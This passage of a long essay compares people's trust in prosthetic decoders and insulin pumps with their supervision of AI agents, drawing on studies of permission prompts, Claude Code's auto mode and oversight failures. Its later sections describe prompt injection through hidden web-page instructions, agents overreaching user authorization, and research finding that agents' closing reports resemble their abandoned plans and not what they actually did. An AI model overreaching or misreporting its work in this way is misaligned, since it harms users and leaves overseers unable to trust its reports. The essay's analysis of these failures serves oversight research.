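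The errors alone don't show how much the user and the device are each learning. A sequence of 10°, 2° and 0.4° fits a user who corrects 60% of each error and a device that corrects 20%, but also the reverse. The difference would appear only if the device stopped learning. After one more attempt at a 10° error, the first user would have 4° left and the second 8°.

### Decoders that retrain

A myoelectric prosthesis can learn through its decoder, the software that turns muscle signals into movements. According to *Recalibration of myoelectric control with active learning*, machine-learning decoders get worse over time because muscles shrink or grow, users change how they tense them, electrodes shift and the arm changes position. Retraining the decoder can compensate for these changes, but users also compensate for them.

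Tests on recorded signals leave out how users adapt to a device. Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017), in *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, artificially disturbed the muscle signals of ten people without amputations and one with a below-elbow amputation. They compared a decoder that chose from a fixed set of movements with one that varied its output continuously. The disturbances affected both decoders about equally on recorded signals, but their effects differed in live use, when people could adjust their muscle signals.

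In other experiments, user and decoder adapt at the same time. In *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025), participants used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target while software continuously updated the decoder. If a participant starts tensing different muscles to stop the cursor from drifting, the software adjusts the decoder to the new pattern, and the participant then has to control a slightly different decoder.

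Theorists disagree about whether co-adaptation is worthwhile. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, show that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation cannot do better than the best possible fixed decoder paired with a user who learns optimally. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) concludes that co-adaptive learning can outperform learning with a fixed decoder under mild assumptions. The two results may be compatible, since designers rarely know the best fixed decoder in advance. But a fixed decoder that is nearly as good has an advantage for trust, because what the user learns about it stays true for longer.

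Researchers also have trouble telling what the user has learned. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) examines a recent experiment by Madduri and colleagues, who found that the decoder's learning rate influenced both performance and how users seemed to behave. Madduri's team estimated each user's strategy by fitting a linear relationship between task variables, such as target and cursor positions, and muscle signals over a short period. They interpreted changes in this relationship as learning by the user.

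Waggoner proves that users who behave differently can produce identical estimates. For example, someone who never changes strategy could look the same as someone whose changes cancel out within each period. The estimates could therefore be wrong, though the proof does not show that the errors are large. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to help separate the user's response from the effects of the decoder's own learning.

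A user at home has the same problem with less data. When grasps improve, the cause could be better technique or a retrained decoder. The hand built by Trout and colleagues poses a similar difficulty, because the machine's contribution is hidden and it is hard to know whether the user or the machine was responsible for a grip. A user who attributes all the improvement to their own technique may be surprised if their grasps get worse when the decoder resets.

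Errors are hard to correct too. With simple proportional control, a user can tense a muscle more or less and see what changes. With pattern recognition, the link between muscle signals and movements is a black box, according to *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, so even a user who notices an error may not know what to do differently. *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025) criticizes self-updating decoders for largely leaving the user out. It proposes showing users in real time how their muscle signals affect the decoder's choice of movement, so that they can oversee the decoder and step in only occasionally.

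### What practice with a stable mapping achieves

Another experiment shows how much people can learn when the link between gesture and movement stays the same, and how much they can lose when it changes. In *Biomimetic versus arbitrary motor control strategies for bionic hand skill learning*, Schone, Udeozor and colleagues (2024) recruited 61 people without disabilities, who wore a bionic hand on the left forearm with their own hand bound. Twenty-one used a natural mapping, in which closing their own hand closed the bionic one. Another 21 used an arbitrary mapping, in which holding up one finger opened the bionic hand, two closed it, and three and four produced two other grips. Both groups practiced for two to three hours a day on four days, while the remaining 19 people had no practice.

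On the first day, people with the natural mapping moved objects faster, and doing mental arithmetic interfered less with their block stacking. The groups did equally badly with fragile blocks, and three-quarters of participants couldn't move one without breaking it. By the fourth day, arithmetic affected both groups about equally, and the natural group was still faster only at the simplest task, and by a smaller margin. Both groups also felt more in control of the hand than before training, to a similar degree.

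Schone and colleagues then gave everyone a new mapping, in which a thumbs-up opened the hand and touching thumb to little finger closed it. The natural group was no faster and no better with the fragile blocks than people using the hand for the first time, and found the hand as hard to control as it had on its first day. The arbitrary group kept its skill, moving an average of 4.6 fragile blocks in two minutes, compared with 4.4 on the last day of practice.

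The comparison favored the arbitrary group, because the new mapping was fairly arbitrary too. Schone and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it doesn't explain why about ten hours of practice gave the natural group no advantage over beginners. They also tested the new mapping in only one session, so the natural group might have recovered quickly. When a decoder retrains, it normally keeps the same gestures, which is a much smaller change than switching to a new mapping.

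Still, the experiment suggests that people can master even an odd mapping if it stays the same, and that those whose control feels most natural may lose the most when it changes. Prosthesis users can't avoid such changes altogether. In a survey that Schone and colleagues cite, 42% of more than 400 users regularly used at least two prosthetic hands, hooks or similar devices, each controlled differently.

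### Testing changes on a simulated copy

Insulin systems also need regular changes because a person's insulin needs shift. In *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (2025), Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues tested a way for users to see the effect of new settings before adopting them. They built a "digital twin" of each participant, a computer simulation fitted to that person's own data, on which users could replay past days with different settings. For example, users could see what would have happened with more background insulin overnight (University of Virginia, *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins*, 2025).

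Seventy-two people with type 1 diabetes completed the six-month trial. All used Control-IQ, and each went through three phases, which the registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, describes:

| Phase | Length | What participants used |
|---|---|---|
| Pump system alone | 2 weeks | Control-IQ |
| Information | 4 weeks | Control-IQ, with graphs and figures on time in range, daily patterns and the risk of highs and lows |
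| Full package | 16 weeks | All of the above, new suggested settings every two weeks, and the simulator |

Participants were randomly assigned to take the phases in this order or in reverse. Average time in range rose from 72% to 77% with the full package, a gain of about 72 minutes a day. Glycated hemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The information alone produced no improvement over the pump system by itself.

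The trial can't show whether the improvement came from the new settings or from the users' experiments, because participants always got the two together. The better settings could have produced all of the gain, with the simulator only making users comfortable accepting them. Or the experiments could have taught users to announce meals and exercise more accurately. The result of the information phase suggests that seeing more data wasn't enough, but it lasted only four weeks.

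The University of Virginia's *Center for Diabetes Technology Researchers Highlight Human-Machine Collaboration for Diabetes Management* (2026) nevertheless attributes the improvement to "human–AI interaction". It also reports that glycated hemoglobin fell by up to 1.2% among participants who started with higher levels. But 1.2% is the best case, and people with unusually high readings tend to have lower ones next time even without treatment.

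People who had the full package first may have kept what they had learned, or some of the improved settings, when they went back to the pump system alone. That would make the package look less effective than it was. It could also look more effective than it was, because everyone knew which phase they were in and the extra attention may have encouraged them to take more care.

An earlier pilot doesn't separate the two parts either. In *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control* (2024), all 30 people received updated settings, but only half also received the information. Both groups could use the simulator, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the pilot. The information raised time in range by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.1-point loss to a 6.4-point gain.

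Researchers could find out what the experiments contribute by randomly assigning people to four groups that get new settings, the simulator, both or neither. That would take a large trial. The pilot's estimate was uncertain by about 3.8 points either way, and narrowing this to one point with the same design would take about 14 times as many people, or more than 400.

Such a trial should also measure trust. An early version of the main trial's registry record, on trials.co, lists only glucose measures as outcomes. Researchers could have asked participants, before and after they used the simulator, to predict how the pump would respond to a late meal. The Virginia researchers suspect that most users' time in range levels off at 70 to 75% because users don't adapt well to the system. Better predictions would be direct evidence that the simulator helped them adapt.

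### A copy that forecasts well but responds wrongly

A simulated copy of a user helps calibrate trust only if it responds to changes as the user's body would. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks trained as digital twins of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, 13 from a Manchester study and 12 from the American OhioT1DM dataset. They checked how well each network forecast glucose, then added 2 to 15 units of simulated insulin and recorded whether predicted glucose fell.

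The table compares three versions of the network with a method that repeats the last glucose reading. Figures are in mmol/L, with Manchester first and Ohio second.

| Model | Typical error two hours ahead | Change in glucose per extra unit of insulin | People whose model responded the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading repeated | 3.3 / 3.2 | None | Not applicable |
| Plain network | 3.6 / 3.8 | −0.11 / −0.03 | 3 of 13 / 3 of 12 |
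| Network trained with some glucose readings hidden | 3.7 / 4.1 | 0.00 / +0.09 | 6 of 13 / 5 of 12 |
| The same, with a penalty if extra insulin raised glucose | 3.9 / 4.0 | −0.29 / −0.19 | 1 of 13 / 0 of 12 |

The method with the smallest error can't respond to insulin at all. The plain network was the most accurate of the networks but barely responded to insulin. The third model predicted, on average, that extra insulin would raise glucose in the Ohio group. People often take insulin when their glucose is already high or rising, so a network can learn to associate insulin with high glucose instead of learning that insulin lowers it.

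The penalty corrected the direction of the response for nearly everyone, but the response still looks too weak. The Manchester participants' correction factors averaged about 1.8 mmol/L per unit over the full life of a dose. A fall of 0.29 after two hours seems small by comparison, since much of the insulin would have acted by then. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the direction and don't claim the size was realistic.

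A user could easily over-trust such a twin. They would naturally check it by comparing its forecasts with what happened, and a twin that forecast ordinary days well would pass. They would then rely on it for a different purpose, predicting the effect of a dose they hadn't taken. If it predicted that five extra units would do little, they might take a dangerous dose.

These results don't apply directly to the twins in the 2025 trial, which were a different kind of simulation. But in a March 2026 lecture, Kovatchev called for moving from models of metabolism to AI that learns from data, according to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026). Twins built on such AI would need this kind of check before anyone used them to choose a dose.

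### When an update changes the device overnight

A software update can change a device's behavior all at once, without the device learning anything. *Impact of Algorithmic Modifications Targeting the Meal Period* (2025) compares three successive versions of DBLG1, a hybrid closed-loop algorithm, among adults in Europe. The updates changed how the algorithm handled meals and high and low glucose.

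| Comparison | People | Median time in range |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.12 with version 1.16 | 269 and 668 | 65.3% and 71.3% |
| Before and after the upgrade from 1.16 to 1.17 | 1,212 | 68.8% and 70.8% |

Time spent with low glucose stayed stable in the first comparison, and severe highs and lows remained very rare. The updates probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The first comparison was between different groups of people, who may have differed in more than their software version. Version 1.16 scored 71.3% in one comparison and 68.8% in the other, a 2.5-point gap that is larger than the 2-point gain from the next upgrade.

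Even an improvement can cause trouble for someone who has learned to work around the old version. Suppose a user's glucose settles at 11 mmol/L after pizza, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 2. The user has learned to add 2 units to bring it to the target of 7. An update then makes the algorithm give those 2 units itself. If the user keeps adding 2 more, glucose will fall toward 3, which is dangerously low. In the two-learner model, this corresponds to *a* = *b* = 1, since user and algorithm each correct the whole error of 4 mmol/L, leaving an error of −4. As with stacked doses, cutting background insulin might not be enough to prevent this.

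Median time in range would barely change if this happened to a few people for a few days. Users need to know which habit to change, so a notice that the pump now gives more insulin after meals and that they should stop adding their own is more useful than a notice that "meal handling has improved." Researchers could check for the problem by counting manual corrections and lows in the first two weeks after an update, with a separate count for people who had often corrected after meals.

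A crossover trial would give better evidence than comparing different users. The University of Virginia describes one for an AI-based upgrade to its insulin system. Half the participants start with the current version and half with the new one, and then the groups switch. If the researchers also record manual doses, they could see how long people keep habits suited to the version they just stopped using.

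## Designing AI agents that act on a person's behalf

Updates change AI agents too, and their users, like people with insulin pumps, must decide when to let the machine act and when to step in. Suppose a user asks an agent to book and pay for a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon. The agent searches travel sites, compares offers, fills in forms and charges the user's card. The device studies suggest several ways to design such an agent, but researchers have tested few of them on agents. Nearly all the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software development.

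### How people supervise agents

An agent's user can supervise it in six main ways:

| Form of supervision | In the Lisbon booking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The agent asks before each action, such as sending a passport number to the airline | Approving becomes a habit |
| Approval of a plan | The agent first shows the dates, budget and steps | The agent may depart from the plan |
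| Interruption | The user stops or corrects the agent during the search | The user has to be watching |
| Taking over | The user enters the card details, then returns control | The user has to work out what the agent has already done |
| Undoing | The user cancels the hotel while cancellation is free | Some actions are irreversible |
| Reading the log | The user checks the list of actions afterward | Errors are easy to miss in a long list |

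People can also set limits before the agent starts, such as a maximum price. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing the result.

Most people seem to combine several forms of oversight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

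Asking the user and letting the user interrupt both depend on timing. If the agent asks about a nonrefundable ticket after buying it, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control". Users can interrupt before the agent acts, but only if they know when to look. In a pilot for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check the agent's screen, even though they could take it over.

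### How often people approve and interrupt

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Usage data suggest less scrutiny. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the coding agent's developer, Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem. If 97% of requests are harmless, approving 97% could reflect either perfect judgment or pure habit. Users don't agree to everything, since they also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents.

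Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out how well people spot danger. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

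The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. People did better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had authorized. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

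| Experiment | How common unsafe requests were | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole coding session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with ordinary prompts | 6 in 12 | 55% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with approval of each action | 7 in 18 | 40% |

The tasks and prompts also differed, so the rarity of unsafe requests may explain only part of the gap. But agents in everyday use rarely make unsafe requests, so the first row is probably the most realistic in that respect.

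Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

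Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who have turned off approvals can only object by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals they would have made when asked for approval. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Users of insulin systems similarly step in when they know about a meal or a run that the sensor can't detect.

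Experience with agents doesn't seem to make people better at finding the agents' errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent whose code sometimes had errors that the visible tests didn't reveal. Participants failed to fix these errors in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but frequent users of agents did no better than others. If the same holds for travel, knowing about fares and connections would help someone check the Lisbon booking more than having used the agent fifty times.

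### Keeping the user's full range of command

A fixed blend of user and machine commands kept the user of a prosthetic hand from closing it completely. An agent can limit its user in a similar way if it keeps pulling the result back toward its own goal. Suppose it is minimizing the total price of a trip, and the user replaces a 6 a.m. flight with a more expensive one at noon. The agent then moves the hotel to the edge of the city to save money. The user corrects the hotel, and the agent switches the flight back. Participants in Mouchoux and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem with a prosthetic wrist that kept turning back to the wrong angle.

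To avoid this, the agent could treat anything the user has chosen as fixed until the user releases it. A stop command should immediately halt everything, including any payment in progress. The user also needs more than one way to refuse, because rejecting a $900 fare could mean "find a cheaper flight" or "I'd rather not fly". Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach.

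Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control so that a person can change the details of an action before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The evidence from agents is indirect, because no experiment seems to have compared an agent that keeps the user's choices fixed with one that doesn't. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors. The agent asked before sensitive steps such as placing an order, but participants were frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them.

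### A declared temporary override

One insulin system has a Boost mode that lets users ask for stronger dosing for a limited time while the algorithm keeps adjusting the dose. A travel agent could accept a similar instruction, such as "Until 6 p.m., book anything refundable without asking, up to $800 in total." Ordinary software should enforce the deadline and the budget, because a language model might misread them. The screen should show how much time and money are left, and the agent should resume asking for approval when either runs out. The limit has to cover total spending, because an agent with a limit of $800 per purchase could book the same $800 hotel three times and spend $2,400.

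Many users now rely on a cruder method, a standing rule that stays in force after the task that led them to write it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule to let shell commands run without a prompt.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that people who first wrote four rules blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. The rule writers also approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40% in the table, because the rule writers saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

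A temporary override might work better because the user sets it with a particular task in mind, but no study seems to have tested this on agents. Because it is explicit, an override could also make automatic checks less likely to misjudge what the user has approved. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, Anthropic's automatic check missed 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user.

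### Stating inability before handing back

When an insulin pump switches to manual mode at 3 a.m., its user has little time to understand the problem. An AI agent booking travel could put its user in the same position if it fills in every page, fails the bank's security check and then asks for help with two minutes left on the reservation. It should instead check at the start which steps it can't complete, and tell the user when it will need their help. When it hands over the task, it should list what it has booked, what remains unpaid and when each reservation expires.

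Agents already stop to ask for help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and 12% of its stops are to request missing credentials or access. The company warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. The data also don't show whether users cope better with a handover when they know about it in advance.

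One result suggests that the effect of a warning fades quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the silent error. The groups were tiny (12 and 6 people), and nobody had warned the participants of a handover. Still, a user who learned an hour ago that a payment might fail could need a reminder when it does.

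Auto mode also hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Claude Code then returns to asking for approval. The user may have checked nothing for hours and then has to judge an agent that has just attempted several risky actions. An explanation of what auto mode blocked would make that easier, but the experiment with the paid testers didn't cover this kind of handover.

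### Rationing alerts

People with automated insulin systems get more alarms than other people with diabetes and ignore more of them. Users would probably also ignore many prompts from an AI travel agent that asked about every click. *When Should Users Check?* presents a model for calculating when an agent should ask the user to check its work. The model uses the probability that the agent gets each step right, the time the user takes to check a step, and the time the agent takes to redo one. It works backward from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time.

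Suppose the Lisbon booking has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent gets each one right 87.5% of the time. The researchers used these values for a shopping task. The probability that all eight steps are right is

0.875⁸ = 34%

If the agent picks the wrong date in step 2 and the user notices only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user catches the mistake at a checkpoint after step 3, the agent has to redo only two steps, which takes 40 seconds.

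In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, checkpoints chosen by the model cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. However, six of every seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look carefully. The model also accounts only for time, not for other harm such as money lost to a mistaken payment. The researchers suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

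Each prompt should also contain what the user needs to judge the request. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless unless one knows what came before. In the booking, the user might have said that only the airline may have their passport number. The agent copies it into a file called "guest details" and later asks to send that file to the hotel. The file name and the recipient both look fine. The experiment compared four versions of the prompt, each shown to 20 people:

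| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

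Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from a log to a stated effect, may have helped, but the difference could plausibly be zero. Better prompts take twice as long to answer as short ones, so users will accept them only if there are few. A hundred short prompts would take 27 minutes, while ten of the best would take less than six.

### Announcing changes in behavior

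An update to an insulin algorithm can make a user's helpful habit dangerous, and an update to an AI agent can cause a similar problem. Suppose an AI travel agent has always chosen refundable fares, so its user no longer reads the cancellation terms. If an update makes the agent choose the cheapest fare instead, the update notice should tell the user which habit to change. For example, it could say, "Check the cancellation terms, because the agent may now choose nonrefundable fares."

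In one example of an announced change, Anthropic said on August 7, 2026, that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would default to auto mode from August 14. Users who had not chosen a mode would get a notice in the product, and those who had chosen one could keep it. The company reported extensive tests of auto mode but did not report testing whether notices changed what users checked.

Telling users that an agent has been updated may lower their trust without changing their behavior much. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, including one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors and found that their reliance fell less than their reported trust. After an update, an AI travel agent could therefore announce the change and also require the user to confirm the cancellation terms on the next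 few bookings.

Prices and availability can also change while the agent works. *EnvOS* (2026) changed the details of a task without notice before the agent's final step, and the agent failed in all ten runs. The agent succeeded in all ten when the review page displayed the current record again. The test did not measure whether a person would notice the change, but a confirmation screen showing an hour-old fare could mislead the user as well as the agent. The agent should load the current price immediately before asking the user to approve the payment.

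### Rehearsing a decision

In the trial by Kovatchev and colleagues, people with diabetes could replay past days on a simulated copy of themselves to see what new pump settings would have done. An AI travel agent could similarly let its user test a permission rule on last year's trips. The user might learn that, under the rule, the agent would have bought 11 of 14 tickets without asking, including one for a trip that moved by a week. The agent could also do a dry run of the Lisbon booking that stops just before payment.

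Replaying past trips might correct rules that people write badly in advance, but no one seems to have tested this on agents. The closest existing practice is asking users to approve a plan. Users reject far more plans than permission requests, which suggests that they read the plans. However, a plan states only what the agent intends to do.

A rehearsal can also mislead. Some simulated copies of people with diabetes forecast glucose well but responded wrongly to extra insulin. Similarly, a practice version of a travel site might always have seats and never reject a card. The agent may also choose differently when it makes the real booking. The user should therefore approve an exact flight, price and payee, and the software should ask again if any of them changes. Hossain and colleagues built this safeguard into their design.

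### Where the comparison breaks down

An insulin pump gets a glucose reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, and its user can compare every one with the same target range. Someone who books four trips a year through an agent sees only four outcomes, and a good weekend in Rome is little evidence of how the agent will handle a visa for India. For open-ended tasks, people may not agree on what counts as an error. In the pilot for *When Should Users Check?*, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants couldn't clearly say whether this was wrong. Reliability and calibrated trust are both hard to define in such cases.

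A user may learn the results of an agent's choices too late to act on them, or never. The traveler may discover the ticket's terms only when trying to change it, and will never learn about a better flight that the agent didn't show. Similarly, cochlear implant users may not know about voices that the processor removes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user.

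Agents can also harm people other than their users. The rule for when to let a device act weighs the user's own losses and effort, which suits an insulin pump. But if an agent sends a colleague's passport number to the wrong hotel, the colleague is harmed and had no say in how much to rely on the agent. Some users take this risk to others into account. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all their own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

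AI agents can encounter people who are trying to fool them, which insulin pumps normally don't. For example, a hotel's web page can contain hidden instructions telling an agent to send the payment elsewhere, an attack called prompt injection. An agent's past reliability is then a poor guide to how far to trust it, because attackers look for the cases in which it fails. Users of agents may also be less alert. According to *Are You Sure?* (2026), delegating a task shifts a person's main question from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

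Protection against known attacks has improved. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, outside researchers tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of its coding agent, Codex. The scenarios were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can adapt to the defense. Travel sites can also mislead without hidden instructions, through preselected insurance or buried terms. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, human supervision helped against such designs but took mental effort. Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention, so they noticed fewer tricks.

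The most important difference may be that agents write their own accounts of what they did. A pump's log records doses, whereas an agent's closing message is generated by the same model that chose the actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, which isn't a failure in itself because a summary should leave out routine steps. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan instead of what it had done. Travelers might therefore be least likely to read about a change, such as a different hotel, when they most need to know about it.

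*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can also sound confident or warm whether or not they are competent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic check because they could lead it to approve a dangerous action, but a human supervisor often has little else to go on. Full logs don't easily solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long logs, and a redesigned display raised their confidence most when they were wrong. For the Lisbon trip, an agent could show the airline's confirmation and the card statement next to its summary, since both are better evidence than anything the agent writes.

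### More confirmations or fewer?

Anthropic argues that making people approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators shouldn't require it. The experiment with paid testers supports this more strongly than the headline figures suggest. The automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers' review to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

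Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but it advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

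Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of automation erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires, so removing people from routine decisions leaves them less able to handle the rare important ones. They want developers to add friction at well-chosen points and help users regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want organizations to rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. Much of their evidence comes from automation other than AI agents, and they argue for these remedies more than they test them.

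Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues blame today's permission prompts for fatigue. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to replace the tired reviewer with software or to give the reviewer a job that people can do well. The experiment with the testers can't settle this, because it compared software with people who answered many ordinary prompts, not with people who saw only a few requests with the consequences explained. The results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that people in the second group would do much better, though perhaps not as well as in an experiment where half the requests were unsafe.

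The argument for fewer prompts also applies mainly to prompts about safety. An automatic check can detect that an agent is about to send card details to an unfamiliar site, but it can't detect that the user would rather stay near the conference than save $60. Claude Code stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35% of its stops. An AI travel agent could have software check every action and still ask the user early on about dates and hotels, when a mistake is easy to correct. It should also ask before it pays, showing the current price, the payee and the cancellation terms.

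## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

To tell whether a budget limit or a better prompt improves how people use an agent, researchers have to measure whether people rely on it where it is reliable and step in where it isn't. The measures they use most often don't show this.

### Asking people about trust

The simplest method is a questionnaire. Sixteen of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed used the same one, the Trust in Automation Scale, and some others relied on a single question of their own. A high score shows that people trust a device, but not whether the device is reliable enough to justify that trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research also measures trust as one overall rating. Someone who rates an AI travel agent 6 out of 7 might trust it equally with flights and visas, or completely with flights and hardly at all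 with visas.

Researchers most often relate trust to reliability by comparing people who used a reliable system with people who used an unreliable one. If the first group reports more trust, the researchers call the trust calibrated. People can pass this test and still overrate a device. For example, they might think a 90% reliable device is right 95% of the time and a 60% reliable device is right 85% of the time. They rank the devices correctly but overrate the worse one by 25 points. Correlating trust with reliability has a similar weakness, because the correlation can be high even when people's trust changes too much as reliability changes.

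Eighteen of the papers instead compared behavior with an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers calculated the best number of images to delegate, so they could classify someone who delegated 18 as over-trusting and someone who delegated 10 as under-trusting. But a participant might delegate 18 images just to save work.

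Questionnaires also ask people to look back. Ehrmann, Litterbach and colleagues (2026), in *From narratives to numbers and back*, a review of research methods in diabetes, warn that faulty memory and current mood distort such answers. A total score for the past few weeks hides how often and how much a feeling changed. They suggest asking short questions on a smartphone several times a day.

This method would work well for measuring trust. A phone could ask an insulin pump user how likely their glucose is to stay in range for the next two hours if they do nothing, and the sensor would then show whether it did. If the user says 80% on 50 occasions and glucose stays in range on 40 of them, those forecasts are calibrated. None of the six studies of AI advice that Fike and colleagues reviewed analyzed calibration this way. The drawback is that asking may prompt the user to check a graph they would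 otherwise have ignored.

### Satisfaction and continued use

Satisfaction is an even weaker measure of calibration. Pinsker, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology*, surveyed 1,435 users of the pump system twice, four weeks apart. Average satisfaction was 9.0 in the first survey and 9.1 in the second, near the top of the scale. When nearly everyone is that satisfied, researchers can't use the score to tell people who let the pump correct high glucose from people who keep stacking their own doses on top of its corrections.

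The same users had automation switched on 96% of the time. But Control-IQ stays on while the user gives extra corrections, so someone who gave them all day could also score 96%. The survey included an open question about how much people trusted the system, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes such as sensor accuracy and better sleep. One man wrote that his glucose was around 5.6 mmol/L every morning and "That's enough proof for me." His morning readings are good evidence of how well the pump works overnight, but not of how well it works after a large lunch.

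The survey went only to people with at least three weeks of use, so it excluded those who had quit early. Of the 9,085 people invited, 16% completed both rounds. Continued use is also a poor measure of trust, as it was for prosthetic hands, which people abandon because they are heavy and keep because they have no alternative.

### How often people override

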